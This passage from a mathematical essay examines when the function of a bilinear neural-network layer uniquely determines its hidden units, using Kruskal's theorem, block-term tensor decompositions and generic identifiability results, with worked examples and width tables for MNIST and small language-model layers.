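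The language models would still fail Kruskal's condition with a very large number of outputs, because k_P cannot exceed R and the condition therefore cannot hold for R above 2n − 2. Counting the matrix that turns a transformer's final activations into scores for 32,000 vocabulary items as part of P, much as the classification matrix counts for MNIST, would not raise k_P above n. The enlarged output vectors would still span at most n dimensions, because the original p_r do, and the Kruskal rank cannot be larger than that.

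### What follows when the condition fails

Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but, as Rhodes points out, not necessary, so a layer that fails it may still have a tensor with only one CP decomposition. For a tensor with ten inputs and ten outputs, the condition covers widths up to 14, but Domanov and De Lathauwer list a result from algebraic geometry showing that almost all weights give a unique decomposition at every width up to 32. With n inputs and n outputs, the limits in results of this kind grow in proportion to n², while Kruskal's grows in proportion to n, so the gap widens for larger layers. Kruskal's theorem therefore leaves open whether the tensors of the TinyStories layers, which have 2,048 units, decompose uniquely.

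Harm Derksen showed in 2013 that Kruskal's inequality cannot be weakened if the condition refers only to Kruskal ranks. Some tensors with k_P + k_W + k_V = 2R + 1, one less than the theorem requires, have more than one decomposition into R terms.

The smallest kind of example has two units with proportional output vectors. Its Kruskal ranks are 1, 2 and 2, and we have already seen that such units are not unique. An example without proportional vectors needs three units. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be independent, and let the third unit have the output vector p₁ + p₂ and the input vector v₁ + v₂. The Kruskal ranks are 2, 3 and 2, so the sum is 7 and the requirement is 8. The tensor

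p₁ ⊗ w₁ ⊗ v₁ + p₂ ⊗ w₂ ⊗ v₂ + (p₁ + p₂) ⊗ w₃ ⊗ (v₁ + v₂)

is equal to

½(p₁ − p₂) ⊗ w₁ ⊗ (v₁ − v₂) + p₂ ⊗ (w₂ − w₁) ⊗ v₂ + (p₁ + p₂) ⊗ (w₃ + ½w₁) ⊗ (v₁ + v₂).

In the second expression, the terms that multiply w₁ sum to p₁ ⊗ v₁, because the p₁ ⊗ v₂ and p₂ ⊗ v₁ terms cancel, as do the copies of p₂ ⊗ v₂. Two layers with these weights have the same T, hence the same function, but their hidden units differ by more than trivial changes.

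Derksen's construction works for any three Kruskal ranks. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, describe it as a collection of k_P + k_W + k_V − 1 rank-one tensors that sum to zero, with any smaller subset linearly independent. If the collection has 2R members, moving half of them to the other side of the equation gives two decompositions of the same tensor into R terms each.

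Lovitz and Petrov prove Kruskal's theorem by supposing that T has two decompositions into R terms. Subtracting one from the other gives 2R rank-one tensors that sum to zero. They show that any N rank-one tensors split into two groups with no linear relation between them whenever N is at most the sum of the dimensions that their vectors span in each of the three modes, minus 2. Each group must then sum to zero. Under Kruskal's condition, the groups can be split further until only pairs remain, each containing a term from the first decomposition and an equal term from the second. The 2R in Kruskal's inequality is the total number of terms in the two decompositions.

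This argument leads to a stronger theorem because it uses the dimensions that the vectors span, not their Kruskal ranks. The decomposition is unique if, for every group of g ≥ 2 units, the dimensions spanned by the group's p_r, w_r and v_r add up to at least 2g + 2. For example, four units can have independent w_r, independent v₁, v₂ and v₃ with v₄ = v₁ + v₂, as in the 3 × 4 matrix above, and independent p₁, p₂ and p₃ with p₄ = p₁ + p₃. The Kruskal ranks of the p_r, w_r and v_r are then 2, 4 and 2, which add up to 8, but Kruskal's theorem needs 10. The dimensions add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 for all four units, at least 8 for every three and 6 for every two. These sums meet the stronger theorem's condition, so the decomposition is unique.

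If we change only p₄, setting it to p₁ + p₂, the Kruskal ranks stay the same. But the two dependencies now involve the same three units, and the identity above gives a second decomposition. Kruskal ranks alone therefore cannot distinguish these two layers.

The stronger theorem helps when a few units have dependent vectors and the rest do not, but it doesn't extend the range of widths. For the group of all R units, the dimensions of the three spans add up to at most m + 2n, so the theorem still requires m + 2n ≥ 2R + 2. When m = n, this gives the same limit, R ≤ 1.5n − 1. Any proof of uniqueness for the language models in the table has to use more than the dimensions of these spans.

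### Layers that square a single projection

Everything so far concerns T, whereas the function determines only S. The two coincide if W = V. Each hidden unit then squares one projection of the input, and the layer computes

f(x) = Σ_r p_r (w_r·x)².

In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) study networks of this kind, except that their units may raise the projection to any whole power d ≥ 2. They call such a network unique if its hidden units are identified among networks of the same kind.

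Their Proposition 35 is a condition on particular weights. Let n and R be at least 2, let no output vector be zero, and let no two input vectors w_r be proportional. The network with one hidden layer is unique if

d ≥ (2R − k_P)/(k_W − 1).

The formula follows from an extension of Kruskal's theorem to tensors with more than three indices. A unit of degree d contributes a rank-one tensor with one index for the output and d indices for the inputs, and all d of these carry the same vector w_r. In the extended theorem, one subtracts 1 from the Kruskal rank for each index, adds the results and then adds 1. The total must be at least 2R, which here means that

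(k_P − 1) + d(k_W − 1) + 1 ≥ 2R.

Solving for d gives the proposition. For d = 2, it reduces to k_P + 2k_W ≥ 2R + 2, which is Kruskal's original condition with k_V = k_W.

Proposition 12 is the generic version. For almost all weights, the network is unique if

d ≥ (2R − min(m, R))/(min(n, R) − 1).

To apply it to a squaring layer, set d = 2 and multiply out:

2 min(n, R) − 2 ≥ 2R − min(m, R).

With m = n and R at least n, this becomes 3n ≥ 2R + 2, or R ≤ (3n − 2)/2. Making the two input vectors of every unit equal therefore does not change the limit, and for n = 512 the largest width is again 767.

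Proposition 12 also gives the degree that would be enough at a fixed width. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 units, its right-hand side is 3,584/511, or about 7.01, so the units would have to raise their projections to the eighth power. Shazeer's shape would need the fifth power. Higher degrees make uniqueness easier to prove because each extra index adds k_W − 1 to the sum.

The degree also matters for layers with a single output. With m = 1 and d = 2, the condition in Proposition 12 fails at every width, as expected, since squared projections can be rotated without changing the output. With m = 1 and d = 3, it holds for all widths from 2 up to n. A single output can therefore be enough to identify the units in a sum of cubes, but not in a sum of squares with more than one unit.

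Usevich and colleagues also give a necessary condition in their Proposition 33, which is that a unique network has no zero output vectors and no two proportional input vectors. If two input vectors were proportional, the powers of their projections would be too, and a single unit could replace both. The gap between this condition and the sufficient one is wide, and it closes completely only once d reaches 2R − 1. They state that their sufficient condition is not the best possible and that stronger theorems would improve it. For squaring layers, those stronger theorems also allow widths of order n².

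Propositions 12 and 35 compare a squaring layer only with other squaring layers. They do not exclude the possibility that a bilinear layer with two different input vectors in some of its units has the same S but a different T. We also cannot apply Kruskal's theorem directly to S when the units have two different input vectors. The paired terms in S share an output vector, so the Kruskal rank of the output vectors is 1, and the sum of the Kruskal ranks is too small to meet Kruskal's condition at any width.

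## What the function alone determines: sums of products of linear forms

A layer with two hidden units can compute f(x) = (x₁², x₂²) by squaring x₁ and x₂ and sending the results to separate outputs. This layer has W = V, so T equals S, and simultaneous diagonalisation shows that T has only one CP decomposition. Another layer of width two computes the same function, and so has the same S, but it has a different T. Its units compute x₁·x₁ and (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂), and x₂² is the first product minus the second.

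We can rewrite any two squaring units in this way. If they square a = w₁·x and b = w₂·x, then for every t > 0

p₁a² + p₂b² = (p₁ + t p₂) a² − p₂ (√t a − b)(√t a + b).

A bilinear layer with two or more squaring units is therefore never identified, or even finitely identified, however many inputs and outputs it has. Usevich and colleagues compare a squaring layer only with other squaring layers, so their theorems do not contradict this. *Generic uniqueness conditions for CPD and INDSCAL* (2014) applies the same restriction when it defines uniqueness for tensors with symmetric slices, since it requires each term to repeat one input vector.

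### Uniqueness for T and uniqueness for S

Both projections in a bilinear layer receive the same input x, so the layer's function determines only S. If they received different inputs x and y, the layer would compute P((Wx) ⊙ (Vy)), which would determine all of T. We could then use Kruskal's theorem to tell whether the function fixes the hidden units.

Uniqueness for S is the stronger property for almost all weights. Suppose that the hidden units are identified, and take any other way of writing T as a sum of R rank-one terms. These terms are the weights of a layer with the same T, hence the same S, so its units must be the original ones up to trivial changes. Of the trivial changes, only exchanging w_r with v_r can alter T. If the new terms exchange these vectors in a set A of units and still add up to T, then

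Σ_{r in A} p_r ⊗ (w_r ⊗ v_r − v_r ⊗ w_r) = 0.

For almost all weights, this equation fails for every nonempty set A. Doubling one p_r adds a nonzero tensor to the left-hand side, so the equation cannot hold for all weights. A polynomial equation that fails somewhere holds only on a set of measure zero. Since there are finitely many sets A, the weights that satisfy the equation for at least one A also form a set of measure zero. Outside that set, no exchange is possible, so T has a unique CP decomposition.

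The converse fails for more than squaring units. Consider three inputs and the outputs

f₁ = x₁² − x₃² and f₂ = x₂² − x₃².

Two hidden units compute f₁ = x₁² − x₃² and f₂ = x₂² − x₃² as (x₁ − x₃)(x₁ + x₃) and (x₂ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The two vectors w_r are linearly independent, as are the two v_r and the two p_r, so T has a unique CP decomposition. But f₁ − f₂ equals (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂), also a product of two linear forms, and any two of the three products can serve as the hidden units. The function has exactly three sets of hidden units, because a product of two linear forms has rank at most 2, and αf₁ + βf₂ has coefficients α, β and −(α + β) on the three squares, so at least one of these must be zero.

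This happens for almost all weights of a layer with three inputs, two hidden units and at least two outputs. Let E₁ and E₂ be the symmetric matrices of the two products. The determinant of αE₁ + βE₂ is a cubic polynomial that vanishes when α = 0 and when β = 0, so it also vanishes at a third ratio of α to β. At that ratio, the corresponding combination of the two products also factors into two real linear forms.

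With two inputs, there are infinitely many sets of units. A product of two different linear forms has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Adding a small enough multiple of the other product does not change these signs, and a 2 × 2 matrix has no other eigenvalues, so the sum still factors. With four inputs, the units x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ from the earlier two-output example are identified. For almost all weights, a layer with two hidden units and two outputs has infinitely many sets of units for two inputs, three sets for three inputs and one set for four or more inputs. T still has a unique decomposition in all these cases.

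The distinction matters when we compare trained networks. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) define a similarity score that equals 1 exactly when two such networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. They compute it from the weights, without data. For two bilinear layers of equal width, a score of 1 means that their symmetrised tensors are proportional. It also means that the layers have the same hidden units, up to trivial changes and an overall scale, only if the units are identified.

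### Why a sum of squares has the wrong terms

Splitting each product into two squares, one of (w_r + v_r)·x and one of (w_r − v_r)·x, turns S into a sum of 2R rank-one terms. Kruskal's theorem can't apply to them because every p_r occurs twice. Even if all the input vectors are linearly independent, the Kruskal ranks add up to only 4R + 1, and the theorem requires 4R + 2 for 2R terms.

No better theorem could prove these squares unique, because they are not. If we multiply w_r by s and divide v_r by s, the hidden unit stays the same up to a trivial change, but its two squares become those of s w_r + v_r/s and s w_r − v_r/s. Every nonzero s gives a valid pair. The product itself has no such freedom, since a quadratic polynomial factors into linear forms in only one way up to scale and order. To identify the hidden units, it is enough to recover each product as a whole, and the terms should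 be of the form

S = Σ_r p_r ⊗ E_r, with E_r = ½(w_r v_rᵀ + v_r w_rᵀ).

The matrix E_r has rank 2 if w_r and v_r are not proportional and rank 1 if they are.

### Decompositions into blocks

*Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms* (De Lathauwer, 2008) introduced decompositions whose terms are small blocks instead of rank-one tensors. In the type that fits a bilinear layer, each block has rank (2, 2, 1), so it is the outer product of a rank-2 matrix and a vector. In *On Uniqueness and Computation of the Decomposition of a Tensor*, Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018) put the vector first and let each matrix have its own maximum rank L_r. They call the decomposition unique if any two decompositions with the same maximum ranks differ only in the order of the blocks and in the scaling of each vector against its matrix.

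For a layer, we set every L_r to 2. Any layer of width R that computes the same function gives a decomposition of S into R such blocks. If the block decomposition is unique, the other layer must have the same matrices E_r, and factoring them gives the same w_r and v_r, so the hidden units are identified. The hidden units may be identified even if the block decomposition is not unique, because the theorems about blocks also allow decompositions that no real layer can produce. A competing block could have an unsymmetric matrix, or the symmetric matrix of x₁² + x₂², which has rank 2 but does not factor into real linear forms.

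When the output vectors p_r are linearly independent, the block decomposition is unique exactly when no combination of two or more of the E_r has rank 2 or less. This is a special case of a criterion that Yang (2013), in *On Partial and Generic Uniqueness of Block Term Tensor Decompositions*, credits to De Lathauwer and proves in a new way. For identifying hidden units, we can replace "has rank 2 or less" with "is a product of two real linear forms". If another layer with R units computes the same function, the independence of the p_r makes every E_r a combination of that layer's products. Since there are R of each, those products are also combinations of the E_r, so a second set of units requires a new product among these combinations. In the example with three inputs, f₁ − f₂ is such a product. The criterion requires R ≤ m, which none of the trained layers in the earlier tables satisfies.

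### Simultaneous diagonalisation of S

The eigenvalue argument for T carries over to S if the layer has at most half as many hidden units as inputs. Suppose that the 2R vectors w₁, v₁, …, w_R, v_R are linearly independent and that no two output vectors are proportional. Put the input vectors into an n × 2R matrix B, with w_r and v_r next to each other. For output directions g and h, the combined slices of S are

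G = B D_g Bᵀ and H = B D_h Bᵀ,

where D_g and D_h now consist of 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal. The r-th block of D_g is

½(g·p_r) [[0, 1], [1, 0]],

and that of D_h has h·p_r in place of g·p_r. If 2R = n, then B is invertible, and for almost every h so is H. Multiplying gives

G H⁻¹ = B (D_g D_h⁻¹) B⁻¹.

The two off-diagonal matrices cancel, so the r-th block of D_g D_h⁻¹ is the ratio (g·p_r)/(h·p_r) times the 2 × 2 identity. Each ratio is an eigenvalue with multiplicity two, and its eigenspace is the plane that w_r and v_r span. If 2R is smaller than n, we can again use the pseudo-inverse of H, and the nonzero eigenvalues for a random g are the same ratios, each with multiplicity two.

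An eigenspace determines the plane but not the two vectors within it, so we need another step to get them. Choose any basis b₁, b₂ of each plane. Because the planes are linearly independent, we can write every slice S_a uniquely in terms of these bases, with one 2 × 2 block per plane. For unit r, the blocks in all the slices are multiples of one symmetric matrix with entries α, β, β and γ, and the multiples are the entries of p_r. In the coordinates s = b₁·x and t = b₂·x, the unit computes

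αs² + 2βst + γt².

If α is not zero, this equals α(s − ρ₁t)(s − ρ₂t), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two roots

ρ = (−β ± √(β² − αγ))/α.

The roots are real and distinct because the form is a product of two different real linear forms. The input vectors are then b₁ − ρ₁b₂ and b₁ − ρ₂b₂, up to scale and order. (If α = 0, the form already has the factor t.)

Take the earlier example with outputs f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and f₂ = x₁x₂ − x₃x₄. If G and H are the two slices of S, then GH⁻¹ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, −1 and −1. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the plane of x₁ and x₂, and −1 to the plane of x₃ and x₄. Suppose we choose the basis b₁ = e₁ + e₂ and b₂ = e₁ − e₂ for the first plane. In this basis the form is ¼(s² − t²), with roots 1 and −1. The factors are therefore along b₁ − b₂ = 2e₂ and b₁ + b₂ = 2e₁, which gives back x₂ and x₁.

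Simultaneous diagonalisation of T uses the eigenvalues of a second matrix to pair each w_r with its v_r. With S, both vectors of a unit lie in the same eigenspace, so they are already paired. We can't tell which of them belonged to W and which to V, but the function does not depend on this.

Any other layer of width R with the same S gives the same matrix H of rank 2R, so its 2R input vectors must also be independent, and the calculation gives the same units for both layers. The general theorem, which Domanov and De Lathauwer restate from the 2008 paper, allows blocks of different ranks and determines each rank from the multiplicity of an eigenvalue. It guarantees uniqueness only among decompositions with the same total rank. The layer with outputs x₁² and x₂² meets the theorem's conditions with two blocks of rank 1, for a total rank of 2. The alternative has one block of rank 1 and one of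 rank 2, for a total rank of 3, so the theorem does not rule it out.

For almost all weights, the units are therefore identified if m ≥ 2 and 2R ≤ n. With 512 inputs, this covers widths up to 256, whereas the corresponding theorem for T covers widths up to 512.

### A Kruskal-type condition for hidden units

De Lathauwer also proved a counterpart of Kruskal's theorem for blocks of equal rank. It replaces the Kruskal rank of the input vectors by a number k′ that counts whole units. For a bilinear layer, k′ is the largest number such that the input vectors of every k′ units, 2k′ vectors in all, are linearly independent. As Domanov and De Lathauwer state it, the condition has one term for each of the three factors. In S, the two input factors of a block contain the same two vectors in a different order, so both terms equal k′ and the condition becomes

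k_P + 2k′ ≥ 2R + 2.

Nothing in the theorem requires the blocks to be unsymmetric, so it applies to S.

The inequality comes from the same rank argument as Kruskal's, except that each unit contributes a matrix of rank 2. A direction that switches off k_P − 1 units leaves s = R − k_P + 1 units active, so the combined slice has rank at most 2s. If at least k′ units remain, the rank is at least 2k′ − 2(R − k′) = 2(2k′ − R), which exceeds 2s exactly when the inequality holds. Both bounds are twice those in the argument for T, so the factor of 2 cancels. As before, the directions that give a low rank determine the output vectors.

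The condition alone determines only the output vectors. For T, we could exchange the roles of the three indices and repeat the argument for the w_r and the v_r. We can't do that here, because the rest of each term is a matrix rather than a pair of separate vectors. De Lathauwer's theorem therefore also requires the p_r to be linearly independent. Then for every unit r there is an output direction along which all other units contribute zero, so the combined slice is a multiple of E_r.

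For generic weights, k′ is the smaller of ⌊n/2⌋ and R, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. At widths above n/2, the condition is

2⌊n/2⌋ + min(m, R) ≥ 2R + 2.

With m = n and n even, this gives R ≤ n − 2, and the output vectors are generically independent at these widths, so the hidden units are identified. If n is odd, rounding lowers the limit to n − 3. For a layer with eight inputs and eight outputs, the limit is six hidden units, compared with four for simultaneous diagonalisation of S and eleven for Kruskal's theorem applied to T. Adding more outputs does not raise the limit because k_P cannot exceed R.

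For the larger MNIST classifier, with 512 inputs and ten outputs, the inequality allows R ≤ 260. At R = 260, the output vectors lie in a ten-dimensional space and can't be independent, so the theorem gives only the p_r. We can still recover the blocks by a projection that Domanov and De Lathauwer use in their algorithm. We pick 252 of the 260 units. Two independent output directions are perpendicular to the output vectors of the other eight. Contracting S with these two directions gives two symmetric matrices that involve only the 252 chosen units. For generic weights, the 504 input vectors of these units are independent, and no two of their output vectors become proportional after the projection. Simultaneous diagonalisation then determines the 252 products, and other choices of units give the rest.

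In general, the projection leaves R − r_P + 2 units, where r_P is the rank of P. It requires every set of r_P output vectors to be linearly independent. If they are, the Kruskal-type condition guarantees that k′ is large enough for the remaining units. Generic hidden units are therefore identified at every width that satisfies the inequality for at least two outputs, including widths greater than m.

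The table compares the largest widths that these theorems cover for generic weights with the widths of the trained layers. Two of the trained layers' widths are inferred, as before.

| n | m | R in trained layers | Diagonalisation of S | Kruskal-type condition for S | Kruskal's condition for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 300 | 150 | 154 | 304 |
| 512 | 10 | not stated | 256 | 260 | 516 |
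| 512 | 512 | 2,048 | 256 | 510 | 767 |
| 768 | 768 | 2,048; 3,072 (inferred) | 384 | 766 | 1,151 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,072; 4,096 (inferred) | 512 | 1,022 | 1,535 |

The smaller MNIST classifier, in the first row, is narrow enough for two theorems about T. But it has nearly twice as many hidden units as the Kruskal-type condition for S allows, so neither S theorem in the table shows that its function fixes its hidden units. The language models are further from the condition for S than from Kruskal's condition for T. Their expansion factors are between 2.67 and 4, and would have to be below about 1.5 for T and below 1 for S. As with Kruskal's theorem, a layer's function may still fix its hidden units when the condition fails.

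### Later results for blocks

Yang proved several uniqueness results for generic complex blocks. When both input indices have size n, the results for more than two blocks require 2R ≤ n, so they cover no wider layers than simultaneous diagonalisation does. The result for two blocks, as stated, includes blocks of rank 2 in a tensor with three inputs and three outputs. That case cannot be right, because the determinant argument for three inputs also applies to non-symmetric matrices and gives a third block.

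Domanov and De Lathauwer obtained their largest improvements for tensors in which one input index is much longer than the other. For an 8 × 8 × 50 tensor with one block of rank 2 and all other blocks of rank 1, earlier theorems guaranteed generic uniqueness for up to 8 blocks, and theirs for up to 48. These largest improvements don't apply to a bilinear layer, because both of its input indices have size n.

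For a layer with an odd number n of inputs, one of their results covers one more unit than eigenvalue methods can handle. It shows that R = (n + 1)/2 generic units are identifiable if R is at least 3 and there are at least three outputs. With five inputs and three outputs, R is three, one more than the Kruskal-type condition allows.

Another of their theorems goes slightly beyond the Kruskal-type condition when there are at least as many outputs as blocks. For generic blocks of rank 2, the decomposition is unique if

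R ≤ m and R ≤ (n − 2)².

With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this allows 512 blocks instead of 510. But "generic" here means we choose the two factors of each matrix independently, and symmetric matrices form a set of measure zero among such choices. Extending the theorem to S therefore requires a new proof.

Uniqueness fails for symmetric blocks at n = m = R = 4, although the inequality holds there and four generic unsymmetric blocks are unique. A classical count in algebraic geometry gives, up to scale, ten complex matrices of rank 2 among the linear combinations of four generic symmetric 4 × 4 matrices of rank 2, including the original four. Over the complex numbers, any four of the ten can serve as hidden units, so the same function has 210 different sets of hidden units.

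### Real and complex weights

The quadratic form of any symmetric matrix of rank 2 factors into two linear forms over the complex numbers. For example, x₁² + x₂² equals (x₁ + ix₂)(x₁ − ix₂). It factors over the real numbers only if the matrix's two nonzero eigenvalues have opposite signs. A real layer therefore has fewer alternatives that compute the same function among real layers than among complex ones. If no complex layer computes the function with a different set of units, no real layer does either.

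Generic uniqueness results over the complex numbers, which are common in algebraic geometry, also apply to real layers as long as they concern symmetric blocks. When almost all complex weights of a given shape have identified units, the exceptions satisfy some polynomial equation that does not hold for all complex weights. Such an equation cannot hold for all real weights either, so the exceptions have measure zero among the real weights too.

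We cannot carry non-uniqueness over in the same way. In the case with four inputs, four outputs and four real hidden units, the other six matrices of rank 2 may be complex, or real with two eigenvalues of the same sign, and a real layer can use neither kind. So the number of alternative sets of units can vary between regions of real weights, although it is the same for almost all complex weights.

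## Uniqueness for almost all weights at widths beyond Kruskal's bound

Kruskal's condition and its counterpart for S guarantee uniqueness only up to widths proportional to n. But the tensor of a layer with n inputs and n outputs has on the order of n³ entries, while each hidden unit has only about 3n free numbers, so uniqueness could hold at much larger widths. Theorems from algebraic geometry establish it over most of this additional range for almost all weights, rather than for particular ones. They imply that the function identifies generic hidden units at all the language-model widths in the earlier tables.

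### Counting free numbers

The vectors p_r, w_r and v_r have m + 2n entries between them. Rescaling them with their product fixed uses up two, which leaves m + 2n − 2 free numbers per unit. T has mn² entries, and S has mn(n + 1)/2 because its slices are symmetric. To recover the units from S, we therefore have to solve mn(n + 1)/2 equations for R(m + 2n − 2) unknowns. If there are more unknowns than equations, the solutions form a continuum for almost all weights, with at least as many dimensions as there are surplus unknowns. Generic units can be identified, or even finitely identified, only if

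R ≤ mn(n + 1) / (2(m + 2n − 2)).

For T, the limit is mn²/(m + 2n − 2). *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (Chiantini and Ottaviani, 2011) derives it in the same way.

With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, each unit has 1,534 free numbers, and the limits are 87,495 units for T and 43,833 for S. The 2,048 units of a TinyStories layer have about 3.1 million free numbers in total, and S gives 67 million equations.

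The count agrees with what we found for two units and two outputs, where n inputs give 4n unknowns and n(n + 1) equations. With two inputs, there are 8 unknowns and 6 equations, and we found infinitely many sets of units. With three inputs, there are 12 unknowns and 12 equations, and we found three sets. With four inputs, there are 16 unknowns and 20 equations, and we found one set.

Small models can fail the count at widths where large ones pass easily. If m = n and the expansion factor is 4, the condition becomes

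n² − 23n + 16 ≥ 0,

which holds only from n = 23. At an expansion factor of 3, it holds from n = 17. Take a toy layer with 16 inputs, 16 outputs and 64 hidden units. It has 64 × 46 = 2,944 free numbers, but S has only 2,176 entries, so almost every such layer belongs to a family with at least 768 dimensions whose members all compute the same function.

The tensor T of the same toy layer has 4,096 entries, more than the counting argument requires. In *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms*, Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2016) report a computer-assisted theorem that covers tensors with at most 15,000 entries, apart from a few listed shapes. For these tensors, almost all weights give a unique CP decomposition at every width strictly below the limit from counting. The toy layer's T therefore has a unique CP decomposition for almost all weights, although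 the layer's function leaves a continuum of choices for the hidden units.

### Where the count is not enough

Having fewer unknowns than equations does not guarantee uniqueness, because some equations may be redundant. For example, two units with one output have 4n − 2 free numbers, and S has n(n + 1)/2 entries, so there are more equations than unknowns from n = 7 onward. But two units can produce only symmetric matrices of rank at most 4, which form a set of dimension 4n − 6. The remaining four degrees of freedom give the family of alternative units that we found for a single output.

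Such a case is called *defective* because the set of tensors that R units can produce has a smaller dimension than the count predicts. Defective cases also occur with several outputs. For four inputs, three outputs and five units, the rank-one terms of T have 45 free numbers and T has 48 entries, but Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven list this shape among those with infinitely many decompositions.

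Some shapes have finitely many decompositions but more than one. Chiantini and Ottaviani prove that a generic 4 × 4 × 4 tensor of rank 6 has exactly two decompositions over the complex numbers, although its terms have 60 free numbers and the tensor has 64 entries. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, explain a similar exception for sums of nine cubes of linear forms in six variables. They noticed it when a program unexpectedly flagged it. Published lists of exceptions had left it out because one list summarised earlier theorems with an assumption missing.

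### The rank of the Jacobian at one point

Derivatives show whether a shape is defective. If we change the vectors of one unit slightly, by p′, w′ and v′, its contribution to the output changes to first order by

p′ (w·x)(v·x) + p [(w′·x)(v·x) + (w·x)(v′·x)].

The expressions of this form make up the unit's tangent space, which generically has dimension m + 2n − 2. By Terracini's lemma, the tangent space at a generic point of the set of all tensors that R units can produce is the span of the R units' tangent spaces. This span's dimension is the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the entries of S with respect to the weights.

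If the Jacobian of S with respect to the weights has rank R(m + 2n − 2), rescaling within units is the only small change of the weights that keeps S fixed to first order. When this holds for almost all weights, generic units are finitely identified, because a continuum of solutions would require other directions in which S does not change, and polynomial equations with only isolated solutions have finitely many. Usevich and colleagues state that full Jacobian rank is equivalent to finite identifiability for networks whose units take powers of single projections.

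If the matrix has full rank for one choice of weights, it has full rank for almost all of them. A matrix has rank at least k if some k × k submatrix has a nonzero determinant, and here that determinant is a polynomial in the weights. If the polynomial is nonzero at one point, it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. The rank calculation has to be exact. It can be done with integers modulo a prime, because the rank modulo a prime never exceeds the true rank. A deficient rank at a random point suggests that the shape is defective but does not prove it.

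With two units and one output, the first unit's tangent space contains every product of w₁·x or v₁·x with another linear form, and the second unit's contains every product of w₂·x or v₂·x with another linear form. Both spaces contain (w₁·x)(w₂·x) and the three other products that take one factor from each unit. These four products account for the four missing dimensions. With several outputs, the first tangent space contains p₁(w₁·x)(w₂·x). In the second, any component outside the direction p₂ is a multiple of (w₂·x)(v₂·x), which (w₁·x)(w₂·x) is not. If p₁ and p₂ are not proportional and there are at least three inputs, generic tangent spaces intersect only at zero.

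For a TinyStories layer, the Jacobian of S has 67 million rows, too many for a routine rank calculation. Chiantini and Ottaviani used a computer algebra system to run a stricter test on T at random points. This test proves full uniqueness, but they stopped at 7 × 7 × 7 because the next size took too much time and memory. We therefore need theorems for the sizes of trained layers.

### Theorems for T

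Chiantini and Ottaviani's main theorem orders the three dimensions of the tensor by size and uses the two smallest, a and b. If 2^α and 2^β are the largest powers of two that do not exceed a and b, then generic tensors of rank R have a unique decomposition for

R ≤ 2^(α + β − 2).

For n = m = 512, this gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536. They also give a simpler bound, (a + 1)(b + 1)/16, which is only 16,448 here. Both are far above 2,048. They use induction in the proof, splitting one index of the tensor into two parts, distributing the terms between the parts and reducing the claim to smaller tensors.

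A different approach does not reach as far for layers of this shape. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, start from conditions on particular weights and work out when generic weights satisfy them. For m = n their result is

R ≤ 2n − 1 − √n,

or 1,000 units when n = 512. That is 233 more than Kruskal's condition allows, but it still does not reach an expansion factor of 2. It was already known that generic complex tensors have a unique decomposition at still larger widths, and they list this result too. With m = n, it covers

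R ≤ n³/(3n − 2) − n,

which is 86,983 units for n = 512, only 512 fewer than the limit from counting. Both they and Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven explain why such complex results hold for real tensors as well. For almost all weights of the trained shapes, T therefore has only one CP decomposition.

### Uniqueness for S with at least as many outputs as units

If m is at least R, generic output vectors are linearly independent. As we saw in the discussion of blocks, a second set of units can then exist only if some combination of the matrices E_r is a new product of two linear forms. The general trisecant lemma, a classical result, states when no such product exists.

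The lemma concerns a set X of vectors defined by polynomial equations. X must be closed under scaling, span the whole space and not be a union of two smaller sets defined by polynomial equations. If R is at most the codimension of X (the dimension of the space minus that of X), then the span of R generic elements of X contains no elements of X except scalar multiples of those R elements.

Over the complex numbers, the products of two linear forms correspond to the symmetric matrices of rank at most 2. These form a set of dimension 2n − 1 in a space of dimension n(n + 1)/2, so the codimension is (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. Generic hidden units are therefore identified if

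R ≤ m and R ≤ (n − 1)(n − 2)/2.

With three inputs, the codimension is 1, and two units already had three solutions. With four inputs, the codimension is 3, so three units are identified when there are enough outputs, but four units are not.

The lemma gives similar limits for the other two cases. Rank-one n × n matrices have codimension (n − 1)², and symmetric rank-one matrices have codimension n(n − 1)/2. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove these bounds for T and for layers that square a single projection, respectively, again with R ≤ m.

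For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the codimension is 130,305, so the other requirement, R ≤ m, sets the limit. The lemma therefore covers up to 512 units, only two more than the Kruskal-type condition for S.

### Uniqueness for S with more units than outputs

To go beyond R = m, we can first rule out defectivity and then show that finitely many solutions means one solution. Casarotti and Mella (2019), in *From non Defectivity to Identifiability*, connected these two questions. Massarenti and Mella (2022), in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*, then improved the main result. In terms of hidden units, their theorem says that R generic units are identified over the complex numbers if

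- the free numbers of R + 1 units do not exceed the number of entries of S,
- the tangent space of a generic unit belongs to only finitely many units up to scale, and
- the shape is not defective at width R + 1.

Room for an extra unit is necessary. In the 4 × 4 × 4 exception, six terms have 60 free numbers, and a seventh would bring the total to 70, more than the tensor's 64 entries. The sums of nine cubes have 54 free numbers, and a tenth cube would bring the total to 60, more than the 56 coefficients.

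The tangent-space requirement holds for the units of a bilinear layer with at least two inputs and two outputs. For an output direction u perpendicular to p, the component of the tangent space along u contains only multiples of (w·x)(v·x). For any other u, it contains many quadratic forms that differ by more than scale. The tangent space therefore determines which directions are perpendicular to p, and so determines both p and the product (w·x)(v·x) up to scale. With one output, no nonzero u is perpendicular to p. The tangent space then depends only on the plane that w and v span, so infinitely many units share it and the theorem does not apply.

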